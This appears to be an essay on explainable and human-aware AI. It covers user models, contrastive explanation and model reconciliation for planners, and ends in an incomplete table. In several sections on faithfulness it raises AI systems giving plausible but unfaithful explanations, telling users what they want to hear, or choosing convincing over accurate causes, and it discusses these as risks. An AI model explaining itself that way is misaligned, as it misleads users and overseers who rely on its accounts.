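# Explaining AI reasoning to people: human-aware AI and the case for modelling the user

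## The gap between how an AI system decides and what its user can follow

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why a system decided as it did. It began in the 1970s with medical programs that could print the rules behind a diagnosis. Work picked up again in the 2010s, when many systems learned from data and even their developers often could not say how a result came about. Researchers in human-aware AI hold that a system can explain itself well only if it has some model of what its user knows, what they expect, and how much they can work out for themselves. Other researchers think this requirement is too demanding or misplaced.

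In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, the written version of a 2018 address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Arizona State University computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2019) describes a robot searching a disaster site for injured people while a human commander directs it remotely. The robot and commander start with the same map, but the robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest path. It can clear the debris and go the way the commander expects, which would take a lot of effort and may be impossible. Or it can take the best route still open, but the commander's map still shows the shortest path as clear, so the robot would appear to be taking a longer route for no apparent reason.

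If the robot takes the longer route, it only has to tell the commander that the short path is blocked. The commander doesn't need the robot's whole new map or a printout of its route-finding procedure. But to pick out that one fact from everything the robot has recorded since it set off, the system has to represent what the commander's map still shows.

### Three gaps

The rescue case is easy because the commander can follow the robot's choice once he or she has the missing fact. In *Human-aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) distinguishes three differences between system and user that can make the system's decisions hard to follow: knowledge, inferential capability and vocabulary.

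The commander with the outdated map lacks knowledge about the world. Users can also lack knowledge about the robot itself, which is probably more common with unfamiliar machines. For example, suppose a user asks a robot for tea and watches it pour cold water over the tea bag. The user does not know that the robot cannot safely handle a kettle but can put a cup in a microwave.

A gap in inference remains even when both sides have the same facts. Suppose the commander receives the full updated map, with forty blocked passages. The robot's planner compares thousands of routes and the commander cannot, so the chosen route may still look odd. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, attribute this to bounded rationality, meaning that people reason with limited time and memory and so may reach a different decision from the same information.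 A proof that the route is best does not help much. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, remark that a certificate of optimality running to gigabits may work for another program but not for a person. Users can also be puzzled because the system plans badly and misses a sensible plan.

The third gap, in vocabulary, occurs when a system works with concepts its user does not have. A robot that plans with a neural network may have nothing inside it that corresponds to "passage" or "debris", only numerical features learned in training. A person or another program must translate these before the commander can hear a reason. Even when user and system share a word, they may apply it to different objects. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, a 2021 paper on using human-readable symbols as a common language, raises the possibility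 that for systems better than any human at a task, existing human concepts will not be enough for a helpful explanation. People would then have to learn new concepts.

Researchers have studied some of these gaps much more than others. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, reviewed 46 papers from four major AI conferences, all on systems that make a series of decisions around people. The great majority modelled what the person knows. A few modelled how the person reasons, and fewest of all dealt with the person's vocabulary. So the best-developed methods address the gap that is easiest to close, and their success there may not carry over to the other two.

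In a talk abstract from the same year as the article, Sreedharan compares the gap between AI systems and their users to the "double empathy problem", a theory the sociologist Damian Milton proposed in 2012. Milton argued that autistic people's social difficulties come from differences in communication and thinking between them and non-autistic people, so the misunderstanding is mutual. Sreedharan sees the same problem between AI systems and their users, but worse, because the user may be facing a truly alien intelligence. The comparison is useful insofar as it discourages treating a puzzled user as simply ignorant. It is loose, though, because two people who misread each other still share a great deal that a person and a neural network do not. Human-aware AI also puts most of the work of adjusting on one party, which Milton's account gives no reason to do.

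### Human-aware AI and the two models of the user

Kambhampati writes that early systems with a human in the loop used people as a crutch for whatever the machine could not do, so the burden of adapting fell on people, who had to be "AI-aware". Some later systems relied on people in the same way. Sreedharan and colleagues cite the first versions of Tesla's driving assistant, whose designers seemed to assume that a driver could return to full alertness and take over whenever something unforeseen happened.

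Human-aware AI turns this round. The term covers AI that its designers build to take into account the goals, beliefs and expectations of the people it works with, including what those people believe about the AI itself. It has looser boundaries than its users sometimes suggest. *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI* (2022) points out that Kambhampati's address never formally defines it, and offers motivations and examples instead. Tulli and colleagues later proposed two conditions: the designers acknowledge that the system will interact with people, and they consider modelling those people when they design it. By that test a designer who considers a user model and decides against one has still built a human-aware system, which lets in nearly everybody. The dispute over explanation concerns a stronger claim, that the system should actually have such a model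 and use it. (Neighbouring labels mark different concerns. "Human-centred" work is about the user's experience, "human-compatible" work mostly about safety and ethics, and "human-in-the-loop" now often means that people help to train the system.)

Two ideas from psychology help explain this gap. A mental model is a person's picture of how a system or task works, used to predict what will happen next. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Psychologists test for it in children with the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" can keep Sally's false belief apart from the facts. The rescue robot faces a similar test, because it has to plan with the true map while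 keeping track of a commander whose map is out of date.

Researchers in this tradition write M^R for the model the system plans from, which consists of facts, actions, costs and goals. (The R stands for "robot", but they use it for any AI system.) A system may also model two things about the user. The first, M^H, is the user's own goals and abilities, which the system needs to model in order to help, for instance by fetching a tool before someone asks. The second, M^R_h, is what the user takes M^R to be. It matters most for explanation, because people use it to make sense of what the system does. Zahedi and colleagues note that when M^R_h is wrong, correct behaviour can look surprising or incomprehensible. M^R_h may even describe something the robot can't do, as when debris blocks the route on the commander's old map. The system only ever has an estimate of M^R_h, which can also be wrong.

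The user reasons from M^R_h to predict what the system will decide. That prediction can be wrong because M^R_h differs from M^R (the knowledge gap) or because the user and the system reason differently from the same model (the inference gap). Sreedharan treats these two gaps as sources of confusion and the vocabulary gap as a barrier to resolving it. That division seems a little too neat, since a system that plans around a distinction its user has never drawn will also surprise the user.

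A decision can surprise people and still be correct. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an excellent chess move. Onlookers want an explanation because they don't expect this of a toddler. By the same logic, people need fewer explanations as their expectations become more accurate, which is why people who have worked together for years can manage with few words.

There is reason to think that users often have a poor picture of current AI systems. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practising chess endgames. The models could write hundreds of valid lines of code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled the board with illegal positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but would have checked the chess. Mineault and colleagues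 allow that later models may well get this task right, but they argue that people badly misjudge how an AI system's behaviour carries over from one task to another, because people assume a human mix of strengths and weaknesses. In the notation above, users fill in M^R_h from what they know of other people.

### Explanations for users and explanations for developers

Attempts to make AI systems explain themselves go back at least to expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs held specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and the first ones explained a conclusion by translating the rules they had used into English. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), gives an example from XPLAIN, a medical adviser. If the program requested a patient's serum calcium and the doctor typed "Why?", it replied that the goal was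 to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

An answer like that is accurate, but it can't explain anything beyond the program's rules. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, contained a rule that an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. It could print the rule but could not explain why living there mattered, because nothing in the program represented the cause, a disease-causing fungus in the valley's soil. Doctors minded this more than the designers had expected. Mueller and colleagues report a ranking of fifteen possible abilities of a diagnostic program, in which explaining its decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. Poor explanations may not be the main reason such programs failed to catch on, though. A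 consultation with MYCIN took twenty minutes, staff had to enter all the data by hand, and the wards had no terminals.

By 1988 Johanna Moore and William Swartout were calling for explanations tailored to the individual user and to the conversation so far, and some tutoring programs inferred from a student's answers what the student had understood. Funding and interest then moved away from expert systems, and Mueller and colleagues describe an "explainability winter" of roughly two decades. Research revived in the 2010s around neural networks that their own developers could not interpret, and much of the new work addressed those developers.

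For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Where organisations used explanations, the readers were usually engineers checking a model before release. Of eight deployed uses that the study lists, five served engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers, and none served the person whom the decision was about. Interviewees explained that explanations often disagreed with what specialists knew, partly because the models had picked up accidental patterns in the data. This made the explanations useful for finding faults but awkward to show to customers. The sample was small and drew heavily on members of one industry partnership, but the pattern has lasted. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommenders,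 cites findings that engineers across fields use explainability tools mainly for debugging and model development.

Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people debugging a system, like this engineer, are willing to work on the system's terms and do not expect it to adapt to theirs. The fact that a method satisfies them is therefore little evidence of what would satisfy the commander.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

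Ordinary users are also easier to mislead, since they can seldom check the explanations they are given. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which correctly report what produced a decision, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. They give the example of a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the program's reasons that has nothing to do with how it reached the prediction.

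One practical test of a faithful explanation is whether the decision changes when the stated reason no longer applies. If a bank's system refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then provides collateral, the system should reverse its refusal. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this test on small open language models. Each model chose among several candidate answers and named a fact missing from a rival's profile, such as a film director's date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. With three models and four candidates, the supplied fact moved the choice to the rival more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). The result did not hold up statistically with three other models, or with six candidates. With six candidates, the irrelevant sentence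 also had more effect in the profile the model had named than in one it had not mentioned. The stated reasons seem to carry some real information about the decision, though perhaps more about which profile matters than about which fact is missing.

Other recent results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' accounts of their own answers help other models to predict what they will do in related cases, and that for the best performers the accounts correct about a third of the wrong predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed a change to the input that should reverse their own answer, and the change did so 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. The first study, however, found no steady gain from size beyond a modest level of ability. *From Plausible to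 Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of such explanations do not suit language models, partly because trivial changes of wording alone can shift a model's answers. For now, it is reasonable to believe that these self-explanations carry some information about the decision, but not to take any single one on trust.

This matters especially for human-aware AI, because a system that models its listener can leave out what the listener already knows but can also work out what the listener would like to hear. Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training systems end to end on whichever explanations make users happy.

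### The question that divides the field

Human-aware AI researchers argue that a system must model its user in order to explain itself. Their method, model reconciliation, corrects the user's picture of the system until the decision makes sense in it. They point to evidence that people's own explanations are contrastive (why this rather than that?) and selective. One alternative is to let users ask questions, which show what they are missing, so the system doesn't have to guess. Another is to teach users the system's own concepts, on the view that familiar words cannot express some of its reasons. Some researchers would describe the system accurately and in the same way to everyone, and leave users to take what they need. The most radical proposal is to stop explaining recommendations altogether and have the machine help people weigh the options themselves.

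## How people explain: by contrast, by selection and with the listener in mind

Much of the case for giving an AI system a model of its user comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings for AI researchers. People explain why one thing happened rather than another. They pick one or two causes out of many. They want causes more than probabilities, so a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did. And they explain things in conversation, adapting what they say to what they think the other person believes.

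Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argue in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers design explanations for themselves, and that those who know a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson needs. This is one reason to want machines to explain things as people do. Of the 17 papers they checked from a workshop's reading list on explainable AI, only one based its method on research into human explanation, and four tested their explanations on people. The sample is tiny and they offer it only as an illustration, but the result fits what Bhatt and colleagues later heard from organisations, where engineers were the main readers of explanations.

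People attribute beliefs and aims even to simple shapes moving on a screen, so they will probably expect a machine to explain itself much as a person would. Human explanations are short and often easier to produce than a full account of the causes.

### Fact and foil

A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people usually explain it by the spark alone. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks what separates causes that explain from causes that don't, and points out that the answer can vary with the person asking. An Indian farmer may blame a famine in India on the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame it on the government's failure to store enough food. They need not disagree, because the drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why India has a famine when other countries with a drought do not.

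A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is the alternative that the asker has in mind. In 1990 Lipton proposed a rule called the Difference Condition, which says that the explanation must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Under this rule, the drought explains why the famine happened that year rather than in other years, which had no drought, but not why it happened in that country rather than in the others, which had a drought too.

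A rival rule from the philosopher David Lewis shows why the wording of the Difference Condition matters. Lewis proposed explaining why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. He explained why he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him. His wish to be among friends would not explain the choice, since he had friends in both places. But Lipton points out that if both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. The Difference Condition excludes it because Oxford made a corresponding invitation.

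Lipton admits that his rule is unfinished. It does not define a counterpart or specify how to handle several differences, and it is easy to apply only when both cases are real, like two years or two countries. This last limitation matters for AI because the alternative to a system's decision usually never happened. The rescue robot, for example, took the long way round and never tried the short path. A program can often address this by simulating the alternative and comparing the two runs.

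Foils help the explainer decide what to leave out. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner gets a complete list of the causes. Many of them are also causes of the car's normal running, so removing one might only stop the engine. If the owner instead asks why the car is smoking rather than running normally, the answer leaves out all of those shared causes. The owner doesn't have to know what they are, because the question holds constant whatever the two cases share.

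If the explainer answers the wrong foil, the answer can be true and still useless. According to a well-known story, someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he said, "Because that's where the money is." As Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out, Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not doing so. The money would have been in the banks either way, so it makes no difference between robbing them and leaving them alone. People get the joke because they see at once which foil the questioner meant, although nobody has stated it. (They seem to do this by considering what else could have happened.)

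Experiments suggest that people think in contrasts when they explain. Miller describes one by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why a robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished one category from another. Some philosophers deny that every why-question implies a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how something came about, and then want an unbroken chain of causes. They think contrastive questions typically come from surprise. Since surprise also usually leads people to ask for an explanation, questions without a contrast may matter less for AI than for philosophy.

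### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that many AI researchers treat this as closely related to contrastive explanation, or even as the same thing. The difference shows in Miller's example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods into four classes by simple features.

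| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If the program labels a picture "fly" and the user thought it was a bee, a contrastive explanation would say that the animal has no stinger and has two wings rather than four. If the user had expected a beetle, the program should mention the five eyes instead, since beetles have two eyes. The six legs explain neither choice, because all three insects have six.

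A counterfactual explanation can describe any change that would produce a different label, even if that label isn't the user's foil. Many methods look for the smallest such change, which here is to the number of eyes. With two eyes, the fly would match the table's beetle exactly, whereas matching the bee would take two changes. So the program would report that it would have answered "beetle" if the fly had two eyes. That is true, but it doesn't tell a user who expected a bee why the program rejected "bee".

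Some accounts bring the two closer together. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) describes counterfactual explanations as identifying which past events would have brought about the foil. A program could search for the smallest change that gives "bee" and would find the stinger and the wings, but someone first has to tell it to aim for "bee".

This problem mostly disappears when a system has only two possible outputs. If a bank's system can only approve or refuse a loan, any change that reverses a refusal leads to an approval, which is also the outcome the applicant had in mind. The two kinds of explanation then tend to identify the same difference. Loan decisions are a common example in this literature, which may be one reason people confuse the two terms.

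Even with two outputs the match isn't complete, because a foil need not be another output for the same case. Van Bouwel and Weber also list contrasts between two objects and between two times. An applicant may want to know why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. The answer is then a difference between the two people or the two years, which may be unrelated to the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

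### Choosing a few causes from many

A foil narrows down the relevant causes but often leaves several. Lewis lists an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car as causes of a single car crash, and says that there are more. The philosopher John Stuart Mill noticed that people mention only one or two such causes and thought the choice capricious. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that the choice follows fairly regular rules.

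One example is a train crash that would not have happened if the train had been going more slowly or carrying less, or if a rail had not been bent. People will usually name the bent rail as the cause, because trains often run at that speed and with that load without crashing. This is selection by abnormality, which amounts to using the normal case as the foil.

A different foil can change the choice. If an earlier train crossed the same bent rail safely, someone who asks why only the later train crashed needs to hear about its speed or load. The choice also depends on what the listener already knows. A track inspector who reported the rail last week learns nothing from hearing that it was bent, and may want to know why the controllers let a train onto the line.

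There is extensive evidence that people favour abnormal causes when they explain events. In a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager under the influence of drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Jones has taken an unusual route home, and in the other he has taken his usual route but left a little early. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "if only". They were more likely to wish away whichever detail was unusual in the version they had read, the route or the departure time.

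People also rely on their own knowledge of what is normal. Hilton and Slugoski gave participants pairs of events with the same statistical pattern. In one, Sally buys something at a supermarket, as nearly everyone does, and she nearly always buys something there and at other supermarkets. In the other, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing, as nearly everyone does, and he nearly always trips over her and over other partners. Participants saw nothing special about Sally or the shop, but concluded that there was something special about both Ralph and Linda. The difference must have come from what they already knew about shopping and dancing, which a system given only the frequencies would lack.

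Psychologists disagree about the principle behind these choices. Cheng and Novick (1991) argue that people compare how probable the effect is with and without a factor, P(effect | factor) − P(effect | no factor), over a set of cases that the context suggests. On this view, people leave oxygen out when they explain a house fire because every house in the set has it, so there is nothing to compare. This theory makes it little easier for a system to explain itself, because the system must know which set of cases the listener has in mind instead of what the listener finds abnormal.

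People also tend to explain events by deliberate acts. When a man dies of poison in his dinner, they explain the death by the poison, unless they learn that somebody put it there to kill him. Then they cite the murder, even though the poison was the more immediate cause.

### What the explainer believes about the listener

Philosophers have often developed theories of explanation with little attention to the person receiving it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) starts instead from what a speaker is doing when she explains something to a listener. Hilton had already taken this approach in psychology, using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which are to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A speaker who follows them leaves out causes the listener already knows.

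In *Attribution in Conversational Context*, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report on George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Each participant had to explain the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George's character and background, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to name a cause that they thought the listener did not know. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to their company were no more likely to do this than others, which suggests that it takes no special social skill.

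Telling people more than they need can mislead them. Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, expecting higher grades if he studied for 3 hours and lower grades if he studied for 31. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the information at random. People evidently assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason, and they may assume the same about a program that lists every feature behind its decision.

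Whether a sentence is an explanation can depend on what the listener believes. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation to someone who has just felt the water, but an argument to someone who doubts that the water is hot. Similarly, a reason given for the label "fly" is an explanation to a user who accepts the label and an argument to one who thinks it is a mistake.

Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of explanation includes the listener's knowledge, which they represent as an epistemic state K, the set of situations the listener considers possible. To explain an event is to supply facts that rule out enough of these situations to identify the cause. If a listener thinks that either a bent rail or failed brakes caused a train crash, "the rail was bent" identifies the cause, but it rules out no situations for an inspector who already knew about the rail.

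Miller later extended the definition to contrastive explanation. As *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates it, an explanation of a fact φ and a foil ψ is a pair ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩, relative to K. X is one or more variables, which take the values x in the actual case and x′ in the contrasting one. To explain "fly" rather than "bee", X could be the number of wings, with x = 2 and x′ = 4. The foil ψ comes from the listener's question and K from the listener's knowledge, so applying the definition requires assuming something about the listener.

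### The argument for a user model

Miller concludes that a system needs a theory of mind to explain itself to people in this social way.

1. Someone who asks why a system decided P wants to know why it decided P rather than some alternative Q.
2. Which causes answer the question depends on Q.
3. Of those causes, people want only a few, mainly ones that they find abnormal and do not already know about.
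4. A system that explains its decisions to people should explain in the way that premises 1 to 3 describe.
5. People seldom state Q or say what they already know, so the system has to estimate both.
6. So the system needs a user model.

The first three premises are claims about people, and the evidence for them is fairly good if one allows for questions asked out of plain curiosity. Premise 4 is the weakest because it turns a description of what people do into a standard for machines.

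### Whether a machine should copy biased explainers

Miller says that people select causes in a biased way, and that some of the biases are undesirable. One experiment described two people who each took a pen, leaving none. One of them, a professor, was not allowed to take pens. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the other person's. Lombrozo gave people a patient's symptoms and asked them to choose between one disease that explained everything and several diseases together. Many preferred the single disease even when the figures made the combination more likely, and they chose the combination only when it was much more likely.

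Selective explanations may also teach people less. Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct and how complete the explanations in a song recommender were. Participants understood the system most accurately when explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. These results are evidence against having machines give only one or two causes, but they don't refute the idea, because the researchers set the level of completeness for each group and did not tailor the omissions to what each person already knew.

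The best defence of premise 4 is that listeners draw inferences from which cause a speaker mentions. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg imagine a student, Suzy, who needed to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knew one subject well and the other badly, and she says she got in because she passed anatomy. Listeners will tend to infer that anatomy was her weak subject, because they know that people normally mention the less expected of two necessary causes. In the experiments, participants who knew either how the causes combined or which of them were normal could infer the other from an explanation.

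A machine that ignored how people explain things would mislead them even if everything it said was true. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan only when two conditions both hold, one common among applicants and one rare. If it mentions only the common one, the applicant may wrongly conclude that this was the unusual thing about her application.

To explain things as people do, a system needs more than a rule to name the abnormal cause. Kirfel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard in which two balls roll towards a third. Each must first get past its own barrier, and one barrier lets balls through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. When both balls were needed to send the third through a gate, participants named the ball that had been unlikely to get past its barrier, but when either ball would have been enough, they named the likely one. A system that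 always cited the abnormal cause would mislead its listener in the second case.

This defence justifies choosing which true causes to mention, but not copying people's mistakes about what is true, such as Lombrozo's participants preferring a simple diagnosis to a more likely one. Miller does not always keep to this distinction, and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. An explanation chosen for that reason is unlikely to be faithful. Miller also assumes that a system can be certain of the causes of its own decisions, which may be true of a planner but not of today's language models.

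The professor's pen is a harder case, because both people caused the shortage and the bias lies in which one the explanation names. "Because the professor took one" will sound like blame, and a hospital investigating an accident might not want that from a machine. Premise 4 is defensible in a narrower form: a system should first establish the causes as accurately as it can, and only then choose which to mention, considering what the listener will infer.

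### Where the foil comes from

An obvious way round premise 5 is for the user to state the foil. In Miller's invented dialogue with the arthropod program, the user asks why it chose "spider" instead of "beetle", so the program can answer without guessing what the user expected. But many people will just ask "why?", and Miller thinks it may be difficult or infeasible to get a foil from them. The program could treat the question as "why P rather than anything else?", but Lipton argued that answering this amounts to giving all the causes.

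A simpler solution is to assume that the user expected the normal case. If a system diagnoses glaucoma, it could compare the patient with typical people who do not have the disease. This approach requires only a rough idea of what people in general consider normal, which is barely a user model. It will fail whenever a particular user expected something else.

Many methods that their designers call contrastive take the foil from the classifier rather than from the user. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) describes one that takes the classifier's output as the fact and can take the second most likely class as the foil. It trains a small decision tree on cases close to the one being explained, to distinguish the foil class from all the others. It then finds the leaf where the case ends up and the nearest leaf that belongs to the foil class. The explanation consists of the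 conditions that the paths to these two leaves do not share. If the classifier's output was "fly" and the second most likely class was "beetle", the explanation will be about eyes, regardless of what the user expected.

*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) covers programs that reach conclusions by working out which arguments defeat which. The foil can come from the arguments that conflict with the one in question, so again the user has no part in choosing it.

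These are real contrasts, and the runner-up class is a reasonable guess at the user's foil when the user judges much as the classifier does. But people mostly ask for explanations when they expected a different output, which is when that guess is least reliable. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that it is difficult to choose among the classes a classifier did not predict, and that researchers still debate how people choose foils in their own explanations.

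In human-aware AI, Chakraborti and colleagues call model reconciliation contrastive because it compares the system's model, M^R, with the user's model of the system, M^R_h. Miller objects that this isn't contrastive in the social scientists' sense, because the user has supplied no foil. Miller is right about the word, but the two ideas are closer than the objection suggests, because when the system's decision differs from the one M^R_h predicts, the predicted decision is the natural foil. If the commander with the outdated map asks the robot why it went the long way round, the commander almost certainly means "rather than the short way".

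## The human-aware view: explanation corrects the user's model of the system

When the commander asks why the robot took the long way round, the robot can answer in a few words because it can compare its own map with the commander's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned that comparison into a general method for automated planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

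Their argument starts from how people judge a plan. A user compares it with the alternatives they can think of, using M^R_h, their model of the system. If the robot's plan is also the best one in M^R_h, the user has no reason to ask about it. If M^R_h contains a better plan, the robot seems to have made a mistake, even when its plan is the best in M^R, the model it plans from. Earlier planning programs explained a plan by showing that it was correct and efficient according to M^R. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a "soliloquy" because it ignores what the listener believes. For example, a proof that the robot chose the best route may be sound on the robot's map but fail on the commander's.

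A soliloquy, in which the planner explains its plan using only its own model, may be good enough for the planner's developers. Anyone else needs information that changes M^R_h, their model of the system, until the plan makes sense in it.

This argument assumes that the robot is right wherever the two models differ. In a longer journal version, *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) concede that M^R may be mistaken and that a robot can only explain what it believes to be true. If the commander has just heard by radio that a floor gave way, "correcting" the commander's map could do harm. Both papers allow for a dialogue in which the user changes the robot's model instead, but the method only computes changes to the user's model.

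### Plans, costs and corrections

A planning model M = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩ has four parts:

- F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at location 1".
- A is a set of actions. Each has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can do it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false).
- I is the set of facts that hold at the start.
- G is the set of facts that must hold at the end.

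A plan π is a sequence of actions. Its cost C(π, M) is the sum of the costs of its actions if, in M, the robot can carry them out and they achieve G. Otherwise the cost is infinite. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The cost of a plan depends on the model, so a route that takes ten minutes on the robot's map may be impossible on the commander's.

A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models, M^R and M^R_h, and a plan π* that is the cheapest in M^R, so that C(π*, M^R) = C*(M^R). The solution is a set of corrections E that makes π* the cheapest plan in the user's model as well:

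C(π*, M^R_h + E) = C*(M^R_h + E)

To count corrections, Chakraborti and colleagues write each model as a list of simple statements, Γ(M). A statement might be that some fact holds at the start, or that an action requires a fact, brings it about or has a certain cost. One correction adds a statement that M^R contains or deletes one that it doesn't. Every correction therefore agrees with what the robot believes. (Without that condition, the same method could find falsehoods that make a plan look right.)

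The 2017 paper assumes that the robot has an exact copy of M^R_h, in the same format as its own model. This is a large assumption, as the researchers know. PDDL is the standard language for writing planning problems, and Sreedharan and colleagues remark that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects model reconciliation for handovers because a model of the person taking over would be an estimate that nobody could verify.

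### The Fetch robot

Fetch is a real robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both, because the arm comes to rest on the base. A separate "crouch" action only lowers the torso.

Suppose Fetch has to carry a block to another place and every action costs 1. Its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, at a cost of 4. The user thinks Fetch can move without tucking and expects the same plan without that step, at a cost of 3, so the tuck looks wasted to them.

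M^R contains three statements that M^R_h lacks: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking also lowers the torso. Three possible corrections give eight versions of the user's model, few enough to check by hand.

| What the robot tells the user | Cheapest plan in the user's model | The robot's plan in that model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Works, but is not the cheapest |
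| Moving needs a tucked arm | 4 | Cheapest |
| Moving needs a lowered torso | 4 | Does not work |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 | Works, but is not the cheapest |
| Moving needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 | Does not work |
| Moving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Cheapest |
| Moving needs a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Cheapest, tied with crouching instead |
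| All three | 4 | Cheapest |

The robot only has to say that it must tuck in its arm before it moves. But suppose the user later reads in the manual that Fetch must also lower its torso. The user still thinks that tucking leaves the torso up, so they now expect five actions, including a separate crouch, and the robot's plan seems to them bound to fail. The explanation was true and at first sufficient, but it was no longer enough once the user learned another true fact.

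Chakraborti and colleagues offer a more robust explanation: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. The plan remains optimal if the user then learns the remaining fact. The table shows that a different pair of facts would work equally well: moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. However, I would not call the two explanations equally good for the user.

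After hearing the published pair, the user could still ask why the robot tucked rather than crouched, since both actions cost 1 and either seems to work. The condition on E rules out lower-cost alternatives, but not those of equal cost.

### How much to tell the user

Chakraborti and colleagues judge explanations by four requirements.

- **Completeness:** the plan is the cheapest in the corrected model, so C(π*, M^R_h + E) = C*(M^R_h + E).
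- **Conciseness:** the number of corrections, |E|, is small.
- **Monotonicity:** the plan stays the cheapest whatever else the user learns about M^R, so C(π*, M^R_h + E′) = C*(M^R_h + E′) for every set of corrections E′ that includes E.
- **Computability:** the planner can find the explanation without too much work. This one has no formula, and the researchers measure it in search time.

Doctors face something like the third requirement. They tell patients less than they tell colleagues, but what they say early in a treatment should still make sense when the patient learns more.

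The requirements pull against each other, as four kinds of explanation show.

| Explanation | What it contains | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Corrections for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
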